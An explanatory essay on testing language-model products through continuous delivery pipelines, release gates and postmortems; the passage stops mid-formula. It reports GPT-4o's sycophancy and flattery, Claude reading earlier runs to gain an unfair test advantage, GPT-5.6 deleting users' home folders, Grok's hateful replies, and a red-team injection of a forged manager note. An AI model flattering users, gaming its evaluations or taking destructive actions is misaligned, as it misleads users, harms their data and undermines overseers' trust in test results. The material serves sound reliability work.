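# Testing AI systems before and after release under continuous delivery

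## What is there to test when an AI product changes continuously?

Continuous delivery means keeping software always ready for release by running every change through a series of automated tests. Companies that build products on language models have adopted it, and some now change those products weekly or daily. A change may alter the model, the instructions it receives, the tools it can use or the software that serves it to customers. Testing therefore has to cover the whole AI system, meaning the model and everything that shapes its behaviour in use.

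One model can be used in several systems. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two systems share the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is open to all users, while organisations have to apply for Mythos.

A smaller, hypothetical example is an online shop whose customer-support agent is a language model that can act through other programs. Customers write to it in a chat window, and it can look up their orders and issue refunds. The shop allows refunds within 30 days of delivery. The agent may issue refunds of up to $100 on its own, and an employee decides on larger ones. The shop rents the model from an outside supplier and wrote the rest of the software itself.

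### Integration, delivery and deployment

In continuous integration, every member of a team merges their work into a shared copy of the code at least once a day, and an automated build with tests checks each merge. In *Continuous Integration*, Martin Fowler (2024) credits the practice to Kent Beck, who developed it in the 1990s as part of a method called Extreme Programming. At that time, most teams combined their separately written code only shortly before a release, and releases could be years apart.

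Continuous delivery takes merged code to the point of release. Any version that passes the tests could go to users at once, and whether to release it is a business decision. In continuous deployment, every change that passes goes live without a separate business decision. Jez Humble (2010), in *Continuous Delivery vs Continuous Deployment*, thought that "continuous release" might have been a more accurate name for continuous deployment, since a team can deploy software to a test environment without releasing it to anyone. By his criterion, a team practises continuous delivery if it could switch to continuous deployment whenever it chose.

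Suppose a developer at the shop shortens the agent's instructions. With continuous integration, the developer merges the edit into the shared copy that day and the tests run on it. With continuous delivery, the edited agent is then ready to release, though the head of support may hold it back until the holiday sale is over. With continuous deployment, customers start using the edited agent as soon as the tests pass, so the quality of the tests matters most there.

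### Where the pipeline came from

Continuous integration did not cover the steps between merging a change and releasing it. Jez Humble and David Farley's *Continuous Delivery* (2010) describes testers waiting for usable builds and developers receiving bug reports weeks after they had moved on to other work. The remedy was the deployment pipeline, or simply pipeline, which is the ordered set of stages that a change passes through between a developer's edit and full release. It grew out of projects at the consultancy ThoughtWorks. On one of them, in 2005, the first deployment took an entire weekend, and automation cut that to less than an hour, according to Humble's *Patterns*.

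*The Deployment Production Line* (Humble, Read and North, 2006) describes a design in which several independent test suites run on each build, the quickest first, and each marks the build as a pass or a fail. The team installs the same build in every environment, so that customers get the build it tested, and keeps the previous version in case it has to go back. The quick tests run first because developers want an answer within minutes, and running every test for a reasonably large application on one machine takes over a day, according to *Deployment pipeline anti-patterns* (Humble, 2010).

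With machine learning, a delivery pipeline has to handle changes to the model and the data as well as the code. *Continuous Delivery for Machine Learning* (Sato, Wider and Windheuser, 2019) treats each of the three as changing for its own reasons. Its sample application, which forecast sales for a grocery chain, included a simple release gate, which is a rule in the pipeline that lets a change proceed, stops it or requires more evidence. A test failed any new model whose error rate went above 80%, a lenient threshold meant to show how the gate works. *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) addresses the statistics behind such a rule. Measured accuracy is an estimate, and people have to label examples to obtain it. The system aimed to guarantee, for example, an error of at most one accuracy point with 0.999 reliability, using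 about 2,000 labels per test.

*The Pipeline for the Continuous Development of Artificial Intelligence Models* (Steidl, Felderer and Ramler, 2023) draws on a review of 151 sources and nine interviews. It divides continuous AI development into data handling, model learning, software development and system operations. A company that rents its model does no training, so nearly all of its own changes fall under software development and system operations.

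In the same year, McGregor and Hostetler (2023) proposed extending these checks from quality to a company's wider obligations. Their paper, *Data-Centric Governance*, calls this "continuous assurance", defined as "continuous verification and validation of system governance requirements". A company would turn each requirement, such as fairness between demographic groups, into a dataset and an automatic score. It would compute the score after every modification and keep monitoring the system after release. They object to a single review before launch because a company that finds a violation that late must either wait months for an updated system or release the current one unfixed.

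Two fictitious firms illustrate the proposal. One reruns its whole test suite on each new model and finds that a larger model is better at its main task but less robust to noise. The other skips the noise tests because they take extra effort and the previous version had already been through them, so it releases a model with that weakness. The example is not empirical evidence, but its reasoning applies to any product that changes often. A pass for last week's version is weak evidence about this week's.

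### The parts that can change

A regression occurs when a change breaks behaviour that was previously acceptable. Suppose the shop's model scores 90% on a public benchmark of customer-service questions. An edit to any part of the refund agent could cause a regression without changing that score.

A new version of a model with different weights (the numbers it acquires in training) can score the same 90% on a test as the old one while getting a different set of questions right. It may be better at arithmetic but less likely to ask for clarification, so when a customer who has bought two pairs of headphones asks for a refund, it refunds whichever order comes up first.

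Serving code turns the weights into replies. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next word, and the code draws one at random from the most probable. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the code typically considers only the words whose probabilities add up to 0.99 or 0.999. Anthropic runs this calculation on three families of chips, each with its own optimisations, and a fault can depend even on how many requests a server processes together. In the refund agent, a faster routine for picking the next word might occasionally drop the most probable one and so put a wrong digit in an order number. If that happened only on busy servers, a benchmark run at a quiet hour would miss it.

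Request routing determines which server answers, and sometimes which model. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards sent queries on some topics to a different model, Claude Opus 4.8, in less than 5% of sessions on average, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). If a supplier added payment fraud to its list of rerouted topics, the shop's customers who asked about stolen cards would get answers from a model the shop had never tested.

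The supplier usually controls the weights, serving code and routing, so the refund agent can change even when nobody at the shop has edited anything. Fowler advises always referring to a particular version of outside code, never the latest one. The shop can do this for the weights if the supplier offers fixed versions, but it cannot fix the servers, routers and filters that the supplier uses to run them.

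The shop controls the rest. The system prompt is the set of instructions that the model receives with each conversation. A new line asking the agent to resolve requests in as few messages as possible could stop it from checking which order the customer means. Settings include the reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it answers. Lower effort makes replies faster and cheaper, but the agent may then skip checking the delivery date against the 30-day limit.

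Tools are the programs the model can call, and permissions limit what it may do with them. If a developer changes the refund tool's unit from dollars to cents without updating its description, a customer owed $40 receives 40 cents. Raising the agent's refund limit from $100 to $1,000 doesn't cause new mistakes, but it makes existing ones more expensive.

Retrieval fetches documents for the model to read. After an update to the search index, last year's policy with its 60-day limit might rank above the current one, and the agent would follow the old policy. Memory carries over information from earlier messages or conversations. If the shop trims it to save money, the agent may refund an order twice in one long chat. Filters inspect incoming or outgoing messages. A stricter filter for personal data could remove delivery addresses, and the agent could then no longer tell which parcel was missing.

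Real products show the same pattern. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026), Anthropic traced complaints about its programming tool to changes in the default reasoning effort, the handling of stored reasoning and the system prompt. Its model API was unaffected.

### What a model-level benchmark holds fixed

A model-level benchmark scores a model on a fixed set of tasks, outside the product where it will be used. According to *On the missing benchmarks layer and a potential solution* (Daniel, Ibañez and colleagues, 2026), the task definition, inputs, reference answers and scoring function stay the same in any benchmark. A model-level benchmark also fixes, or leaves out, the prompt, tools and settings around the model, so the shop's edits to its own prompt and tools cannot change the score.

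The score is useful because the test conditions are fixed. A result from March can be compared with one from October, and an outsider can check a supplier's claims. Daniel and colleagues, who want more such tests for Latin America, see two main uses. Public institutions can audit systems they did not build, and companies can give the benchmark to an optimiser, a program that searches for prompts and workflows that score higher. The shop would consult a benchmark when choosing a supplier and again when the supplier announces a new model. If the score fell from 90% to 70%, that would be reason enough to stay with the old model.

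Published scores do not always measure the model alone. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the software blogger paddo (2026) points to Anthropic's results for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which have the same weights but score 5.1 points apart on the Terminal-Bench benchmark. In a footnote to its table, Anthropic attributes the gap to Fable's cybersecurity safeguards.

Fixed test inputs also become a poor guide to performance when real users send something else. McGregor and Hostetler describe the Deepfake Detection Challenge, a contest Facebook launched in 2019 for programs that detect computer-modified videos. The program that ranked first on videos Facebook had produced was about 83% accurate on them, but on videos from the platform's users it was about 57% accurate and ranked 905th. The program that ranked first on users' videos was about 65% accurate on them, and had ranked fourth on Facebook's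 own videos with about 82%.

Daniel and colleagues recommend measuring the system that is in use, and an exam can do this because testers can give the same questions to a whole agent. But a score on an agent's final answers still misses a lot. The refund agent, for example, can refund the wrong order and then write a flawless apology. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) argue in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that many failures are visible only in the trace, which is the record of a run's inputs, model calls, tool calls and outputs.

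### From edit to monitoring

When the developer adds the new line to the system prompt asking for as few messages as possible, the version-control system keeps the text from before and after the edit. The same record should hold the tool definitions, the settings and the model version, so that the team can rebuild the exact agent it tested.

Quick checks confirm within a few minutes that the settings file is valid, that every tool named in the prompt exists and that the refund tool rejects a payment of $101. A few fixed conversations come next. In conventional software, a single failed test stops the change. As Fowler puts it, "99.9% green is still red". But an agent can pass a test and fail it ten minutes later even if nothing has changed, so its release gates need rules that allow for chance.

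In simulated tests, the agent works with stand-ins, which are artificial replacements for tools, databases or users. Here the stand-ins are a copy of the order database filled with invented orders and a second language model playing the customer. This customer owns two pairs of headphones, and the edited agent refunds the more expensive pair without asking which one the customer means. A grader is a program, often also a language model, that labels an output or a run as acceptable or not. It compares the database with the expected result and marks a failure, so the gate stops the edit. The developer adds a rule that the agent must always confirm the order, and the revised edit starts again from the quick checks.

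Past traffic can also supply tests. Record-and-replay saves the data a program exchanged with outside systems during a past run, such as database responses, and feeds it back to test new code. Deployment simulation estimates how an unreleased model will behave after release by using it to regenerate replies in real past conversations.

In red-teaming, people or programs search for inputs and situations that make a system fail harmfully. For example, a red-teamer might type a forged note from a manager into an order's delivery instructions and see whether the agent obeys the note when it looks up the order.

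The shop then tests the new version on live messages in a shadow run. Customers still get the old version's replies, while the pipeline discards the new version's replies and blocks its refunds. The shop can compare the refunds the old version pays with those the new version would have paid, but it cannot learn how a customer would have answered the new version's question, because the customer never sees it.

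A canary release gives the new version to a small share of users first, perhaps 1% of conversations, and the team watches for harm before releasing it to more. The first group need not be random. Fowler (2013), in *Continuous Delivery*, mentions a retailer that opened a new online system to its employees, then to invited premium customers and finally to everyone.

Runtime monitoring is the continuous measurement of a released system's inputs, actions, outputs and effects. It begins with the canary and continues after full release. The shop might count refunds per thousand conversations and how many of those refunds staff later reverse. Huo and colleagues recommend automatic alerts for unusual sequences of tool calls and for steps that fail repeatedly. McGregor and Hostetler propose turning each incident into a test for the next version.

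| Stage | Methods | Source of the inputs | What happens to replies and refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | Version control, review by a colleague | None | The agent does not run |
| Quick checks | Code tests, fixed conversations; a model-level benchmark if the model is new | Developers and benchmark authors | They stay inside the test |
| Simulated tests | Stand-ins, record-and-replay, deployment simulation | Invented customers and past conversations | They reach only artificial or recorded surroundings |
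| Red-teaming | Search by people and by attack programs | Attackers working for the shop | They reach only a test copy |
| Shadow run | New version alongside the old one | Live customers | The pipeline discards replies and blocks refunds |
| Canary release | Limited release with close monitoring | A small share of live customers | They are real for that share |
| Full release | Wider release, with the old version ready | All customers | They are real |
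| Monitoring | Runtime monitoring, alerts, user reports | All customers | They are real, and staff can halt the agent |

Release gates separate the stages. Their order is a convention, and Humble and colleagues already ran many tests in parallel and let some builds skip some of them. How much testing an edit needs depends on what it could break. Anthropic's ordinary routine in 2025 had fewer stages than the table lists. It relied on benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance metrics, along with spot checks by engineers and a small canary group before wider release. Three separate faults got through these checks that August.

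## What did releases that passed their tests get wrong?

After a release goes wrong, a company sometimes publishes a postmortem explaining what changed, how the fault got past the tests and how engineers fixed it. Anthropic published one for its three faults of August 2025 and another in 2026 for its programming tool, Claude Code. OpenAI and xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, have published one each. The four postmortems describe eight faults in products that already had release tests.

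### OpenAI's GPT-4o update, April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them whether or not they were right. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential", as Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025).

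OpenAI trains an update by having the model write responses, scoring them with several reward signals and making high-scoring responses more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes this signal and several other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it alone.

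The combined update then went through the usual release tests. Results generally looked good on offline evaluations, which score a model on fixed datasets, in areas such as maths, coding and personality. Safety evaluations could block a release, but they dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the update to a small group of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The group liked the update, and four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that these users were also more likely to come back to ChatGPT every day.

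Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought that the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because of the positive signals from users. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss it. OpenAI has since promised to block releases based on such judgements, even when the metrics are good. The policy will probably stop some harmless updates too, and OpenAI does not report in its postmortem how often testers' doubts have proved unfounded.

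The A/B test was poor evidence because one of the measures OpenAI used to compare versions was thumbs-up ratings, which the update had partly trained the model to earn. A model trained this way should do well on the test whether or not its answers are better. The online shop could make the same mistake with its refund agent if it judged new versions by customers' ratings. An agent that paid refunds after the 30-day limit would then look like an improvement.

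A sycophancy evaluation could have exposed the fault. A simple version gives the model the same business plan twice, once as the user's own work and once as a stranger's, and compares its assessments. OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy, and Anthropic had developed an evaluation for it in 2022. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the release process. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, agrees that the company should have had such tests. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, he also asks what they would have shown, since a test prevents a release only if its result is clear enough to act on.

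OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April. Users complained right away, and by Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw it. Late that night engineers changed the system prompt, which reduced much of the harm without changing the model. On Monday they began a full rollback to the previous version, which took around 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable. Some users therefore had the faulty version for about five days. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

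The rollback did not remove all of the sycophancy. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and the restored version from late March was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries explain that OpenAI did not want to go back further and lose that version's gains in maths, science and coding. A test that compares each version only with the one before it can miss a slow drift like this, because each step may look acceptable.

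### Anthropic's serving faults, August and September 2025

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic found faults in the software and servers that run its Claude models. The first began on 5 August, when routing software sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for an upcoming version that could take in a million tokens (words or parts of words) at once. At first the error affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread work across its servers sent more requests to the wrong place, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.

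Routing was "sticky", so a conversation that reached the wrong server tended to stay there. Some users therefore had one bad reply after another while others saw nothing unusual. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. Customers who reached Claude through other companies' clouds were affected much less. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September, and the rollout to its own platforms and Google's took until 16 September.

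On 25 August a configuration error on one type of chip began to corrupt output. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an English answer might contain a Thai word, or code might contain an obvious syntax error. The error affected Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic reversed the change. Willison (2025) reports in *Anthropic status* that the error affected the two Opus models for 56.5 hours.

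The third fault involved a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a chip. Anthropic's code calculated the probability of each possible next token with 16-bit numbers, but the compiler converted some steps to 32 bits. As a result, different steps sometimes identified different tokens as the most probable, and the most probable token disappeared from the choices. Engineers noticed this in December 2024 and added a workaround.

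On 26 August 2025 Anthropic released code that fixed the mismatch, and it removed the workaround. The workaround had also been masking a second defect, in a fast routine that finds the most probable tokens. The routine sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only with certain model configurations and when the server processed certain numbers of requests together. Switching on debugging tools could also change the outcome. Anthropic rolled back the code for Claude Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September, after noticing user reports consistent with the defect. It could not reproduce the problem on Sonnet 4 but rolled back the code there too.

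Users began reporting worse answers in early August. Anthropic could not at first tell these reports from the usual complaints, and it did not open an investigation until late August. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with that day's server change. Privacy rules also slowed the investigation by limiting engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback.

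Benchmarks missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. If a stray character breaks a line of code, the model may use the error message to repair it, and the finished program still passes. The scores also varied too much from run to run to show a small decline. Spot checks were unlikely to find the misrouting in its early weeks, when its rate was 0.8%. An engineer who tried 50 prompts in separate conversations had about a one in three chance of reaching a wrong server at least once, and could easily have mistaken the result for an ordinary poor answer.

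Anthropic gives no separate reason why the faults were not detected in its canary groups. The same low rates are one likely explanation. Another is that a fault that depends on how many requests a server handles together may not appear under a canary's lighter load. The misrouting also grew because of a change in how traffic moved between servers, and comparing two model versions would not necessarily test that change.

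A different test could have exposed each fault. Sending identical prompts to every group of servers and comparing the scores would have identified the misconfigured ones. A program that searched English replies for unexpected characters could have caught the corrupted output, and Anthropic has since added such a check to its release process. Comparing the fast routine with an exact one across many batch sizes (the number of requests a server processes together) could have exposed the compiler fault. Anthropic now uses an exact routine and has said that it will run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

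### How an average hides a small fault

If a fault affects a share *f* of all requests and lowers their average score from *s* to *b*, while all other requests score as before, the overall average falls by *f* × (*s* − *b*).

On a scale from 0 to 100, a fault can lower a request's score by at most 100 points. A fault that affects 0.8% of requests can therefore lower the average by at most 0.008 × 100 = 0.8 points. The drop would be that large only if every affected request would have scored 100 on the working system and scored 0 on the faulty one.

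The actual loss is usually smaller. If misrouting cut the success rate on the affected requests from 90% to 60%, the average would fall by 0.008 × 30 = 0.24 points, or about one question in 400. On a 500-question test, chance typically moves a 90% score by more than a point. In the peak hour, when 16% of requests were misrouted, the same drop in success rate would have lowered the average by 4.8 points, but only on a test that ran through the live routing during that hour. A benchmark sent directly to a correctly configured server would have shown no loss.

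A fault that affects a small share of requests can still reach many users while barely changing an average over requests. If each request had an independent 0.8% chance of going to the wrong server, a user who sent 45 requests would have about a 30% chance of meeting the fault at least once. This calculation does not explain Anthropic's figure of 30% of Claude Code users, because real routing was sticky rather than independent and the rate rose later.

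Scoring each part of the traffic separately makes the fault visible again. In the example above, the misconfigured servers would score 60% and the others 90%. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless case in which this method led engineers to a cause. OpenAI's models had begun to mention goblins unusually often. One optional personality, Nerdy, produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions, nearly 80 times as many per response as the rest of the traffic. The engineers then found that a reward signal used to train that personality favoured metaphors involving creatures.

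A team has to choose which groups to compare, and it can form them in many ways, such as by chip type, model version, conversation length, language or time of day. The more groups it checks, the more likely one is to look bad by chance.

### Anthropic's Claude Code changes, March and April 2026

Claude Code is a tool in which a Claude model reads and edits a programmer's files. In the spring of 2026, its users complained for weeks of worse results, although Anthropic had not changed the models. Anthropic eventually traced the complaints to three changes in the rest of the product.

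On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. At high effort, the model sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared to have frozen. In internal tests, medium effort gave slightly less intelligent results but much shorter waits on most tasks, and Anthropic considered the trade-off worthwhile. Users soon reported that the tool felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to see, but most people kept the default, and on 7 April the company restored high effort. In this case the tests had detected the loss, but Anthropic misjudged how much users would mind. It might have learned this sooner from a limited trial of both defaults.

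The second change, released on 26 March, was meant to save users money when they returned to an old session. Claude Code normally sends the model its earlier reasoning with each new message, so that it can see why it made its previous edits. Anthropic's servers keep a temporary copy of a recent conversation, which makes the next message cheaper to process, but delete it after a period of inactivity. The new code was supposed to remove old reasoning once, when a user resumed a session that had been idle for more than an hour. A bug made it do so again at every later turn. Claude kept working but gradually lost the reasons for what it was doing, repeated itself and chose tools oddly. The repeated deletions also meant that the conversation no longer matched the temporary copy, which Anthropic believes used up customers' usage limits faster than expected.

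The code containing the bug had passed human and automated reviews, unit and end-to-end tests, and daily use by Anthropic's staff. An unrelated experiment on the company's internal servers made the bug harder to reproduce. A change to how the program displayed reasoning also suppressed it in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and they fixed it on 10 April.

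To catch this bug, a test would have to start a session, advance the clock by more than an hour and then send at least two more messages. The design called for one deletion, so the missing reasoning would look correct after the first message, and the repeated deletion would become visible only after the second. Code review was another chance to catch the bug. When Anthropic later gave its automated reviewer the faulty code, along with the other code needed to understand it, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not.

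The third change was an instruction in the system prompt. Opus 4.7 tended to write at length, so on 16 April Anthropic told it to use no more than 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final response, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regressions. During the investigation, engineers ran a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each (ablation). One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April. The original tests did not include that evaluation, which could have exposed the problem before release.

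Complaints from outside the company led Anthropic to find all three missteps. The company initially implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame, Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*. Some customers said they had cancelled their subscriptions.

Stella Laurenzo's published independent audit of 6,852 Claude Code session files, containing 234,760 tool calls, found that Claude had shifted from researching first to editing first, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). The symptoms fit Anthropic's explanation, although the postmortem does not confirm every claim in the audit. Nolan also cites Dave Kennedy, the head of a security company, whose team measured a 47% drop in code quality. That figure combines defects, security issues and completion rates,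 so it is not comparable with Anthropic's 3%, the effect of a prompt change on one evaluation.

Anthropic has promised that more of its staff will use the exact public version of Claude Code. It has also promised to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to the system prompt, and to roll out changes more gradually when they might reduce intelligence.

### Grok's obsolete instructions, July 2025

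Grok answers users of the social network X when they type "@grok" in a post. On 8 July 2025 it praised Hitler and published antisemitic replies, some of them without prompting towards Nazi themes, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). In its statement, xAI (2025) traced the behaviour to a code update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time the night before. The update added obsolete instructions to those the model received, but did not change the model itself.

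xAI describes a release process with two stages. It first evaluates a new language model alone, then connects it to Grok and tests the whole system, including its prompt and tools, with red-teaming and a range of simulated X users. The statement does not make clear whether the code update went through the second stage. If xAI tested only the intended prompt, it tested different instructions from those that Grok was following on 8 July.

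Staff noticed the replies that morning and used ablations to find the instructions responsible. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending "politically correct" people. Others told it to reflect the tone of a post and to reply like a human in an engaging way, which led it to join in when a thread was hateful. xAI switched Grok off on X at 3:13 p.m., about 16 hours after the update. The company then deleted the instructions and tested the repaired system on simulations of the threads that had triggered the replies.

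Automatically comparing the approved instructions with the complete text sent to the model could have caught the addition before any user saw a reply. Tests on hostile threads could have revealed its effect. Reviewing only the prompt file would have missed the addition, because other code inserted it.

xAI's account may also be incomplete. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that the company had edited Grok's public prompt over the preceding weekend. The new text told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims. xAI's statement does not discuss that edit, so its share in the behaviour remains unclear.

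### Why the tests missed the faults

| Fault | Time in use | Main reason it got through |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o sycophancy | About 5 days | No release test measured it |
| Misrouted Sonnet 4 requests | 30 days until the first fix | Dilution, and too little testing on production servers |
| Corrupted output | Up to 8 days | Dilution, and no check for stray characters |
| Compiler fault | 9 days for Haiku 3.5, 17 for Opus 3 | It appeared only in rare states |
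| Lower default effort | 34 days | Anthropic saw the loss and accepted it |
| Erased reasoning | 15 days | It appeared only in resumed sessions |
| Length limit | 4 days | The evaluations were too narrow |
| Grok's extra instructions | About 16 hours | The live instructions differed from the intended ones |

Running the same test more times helps only with dilution. A larger sample can make a loss of 0.24 points distinguishable from chance, provided the test includes affected requests. It can't reveal a change in behaviour that the test doesn't measure, such as flattery when the test consists of coding problems, or a bug that occurs only in a rare state the test never enters. For example, ten-minute simulated sessions won't trigger a bug that needs an hour of inactivity.

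File deletions by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 show how specific such a state can be. Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI, who found that the deletions occurred most often when users had given the programming tool Codex full access and switched off its protections. The model then tried to redefine the setting that identifies the user's home folder, made a mistake and deleted the folder. A test run with the protections on could miss this.

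Companies that run many experiments at once find it hard to avoid differences between the test configuration and production. In the autumn of 2025, users complained that Codex had become worse, but OpenAI's staff saw no immediate evidence of a decline in their own use or in the main product statistics. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how the company moved all its employees to the same setup as its customers and removed more than 60 feature flags, which turn pieces of code on or off. Sixty independent flags allow more than a billion billion combinations, so no team can test them all.

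The investigation found several problems but no single large cause. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and repeated summaries of long conversations reduced accuracy. In less than 0.25% of sessions, another bug made the model change language mid-answer. The team had also improved its feedback command, which let engineers trace a complaint to the exact hardware that produced the reply.

### Faults that companies catch before release

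Companies rarely publish the faults that their tests catch, and most are probably recorded only in internal bug lists. OpenAI's account of the goblins is an exception. When the company began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, employees immediately noticed its tendency to mention goblins, and OpenAI added an instruction to suppress it.

The published cases cannot show how well release tests work, because they cover only faults that the tests missed. A catch rate is the number of faults caught before release divided by all faults, caught and missed. A company that missed ten faults could publish the same postmortems whether its tests had caught ten others, a catch rate of 50%, or 990 others, a rate of 99%.

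The number of missed faults is also uncertain, because faults that users can see and dislike are more likely to be reported publicly. Users complain about Thai words in an English answer, for example, but very few would complain about a refund agent that sometimes pays customers who are past the 30-day limit.

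## How can a release gate decide when results vary from run to run?

The refund agent may refund the right headphones in nine conversations and the wrong ones in the tenth, even if the simulated customer types the same words each time. Huo and colleagues note that a failed run may result from a defect, chance or a fault in the test environment. A release gate therefore has to use the share of runs that succeed rather than a single result.

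### Why identical inputs give different results

The most familiar cause of this variation is sampling, the random draw of each token. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most probable tokens. At temperature 0 the serving code always picks the most probable one, which should make replies identical.

In practice, a model's replies to the same prompt can still differ at temperature 0. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total slightly. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that the order can depend on how many requests a server processes together, which varies with how busy it is. The company sent an open model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102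 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

When the company switched to routines that add in the same order at any load, all 1,000 replies matched. These routines are slower. In a separate test, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42. The shop can't make this switch because it can't replace its supplier's routines. Fixing the random seed instead would not guarantee matching replies, because a seed controls the sampling and not the arithmetic, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out.

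Tools can also make results vary. A delivery service may time out during one run, or one run may leave behind data that the next one reads. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports that Claude gained an unfair advantage on some internal tests by reading the record of code changes from earlier runs. Restoring a clean copy of the order database before each run removes much of the problem of leftover data. The grader can also make mistakes, or label the same trace differently on two occasions.

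Small differences between runs grow because each token depends on the ones before it. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran each of 12 coding-agent set-ups ten times on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues, for a total of 60,000 runs. The gap between a set-up's best and worst scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. In one pair of runs at temperature 0, the first 93 tokens were the same. One run then continued with "Let me search" and went on to insert code in the wrong place, while the other continued with "Let me check" and solved the task.

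Testing at temperature 0 did not make the scores steadier, and it lowered one agent's success rate from 31.4% to 20.4%. If the shop tested at temperature 0 but served customers at a higher temperature, it would be testing a different agent from the one its customers use.

### Pass rates, errors and verdicts

The pass rate is the share of runs that the grader accepts. A test only estimates the true rate, which is the pass rate over a very large number of runs. The tolerated loss is the largest drop in the true rate that the team will accept. Suppose the refund agent's current rate is 90% and the shop sets the tolerated loss at 10 percentage points.

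A gate can make two kinds of error. A false alarm blocks a version that is no worse than the old one. A missed regression lets through a version whose true pass rate has fallen by at least the tolerated loss. A test's power is its chance of catching such a fall, so a test with 90% power misses one in ten.

Any finite number of runs leaves a range of plausible values for the fall, and the gate can base its verdict on that range:

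- **Pass:** the whole range lies below the tolerated loss.
- **Fail:** the whole range lies above zero, so the new version is almost certainly worse.
- **Inconclusive:** neither is true.

Suppose the old version succeeds in 45 of 50 runs and the new one in 41 of 50. The measured fall is 8 points, but the data are compatible with anything from a rise of about 3 points to a fall of about 19. The result is inconclusive, so the shop has to pay for more runs or ask a person to decide. With thousands of runs, the range may lie entirely between a fall of zero and a fall of 10 points. The new version is then worse, but by an amount the shop had said it could accept. The team should decide beforehand whether to release it in that case.

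*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) describes a gate with three outcomes, called PROMOTE, HOLD and ROLLBACK. In the paper's case study, the best signal of severe regressions was a measure of how well evidence supported the answers.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose the shop already knows that the old version's rate is 90%. It wants a false-alarm rate of 5% and a 90% chance of detecting a fall to 80%. The test is one-sided because only a fall should stop a release.

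1. If the true rate is *p*, the measured rate over *n* runs typically strays from it by √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), the standard deviation. This is 0.3/√*n* at 90% and 0.4/√*n* at 80%.
2. The gate fails any version that scores below a chosen bar. For an unchanged version to score below the bar only 5% of the time, the bar must sit 1.645 standard deviations under 90%, at 0.90 − 0.494/√*n*.
3. For a version at 80% to score below the bar 90% of the time, the bar must sit 1.282 standard deviations above 80%, at 0.80 + 0.513/√*n*.
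4. Setting the two expressions equal gives √*n* = (0.494 + 0.513)/0.10, or about 10.06, so *n* is about 101. The bar is then about 85%.

Usually the shop has to measure the old version as well, and the chance errors of both measurements enter the comparison. The number of runs for each version becomes

*n* = (1.645 + 1.282)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.20) / 0.10²,

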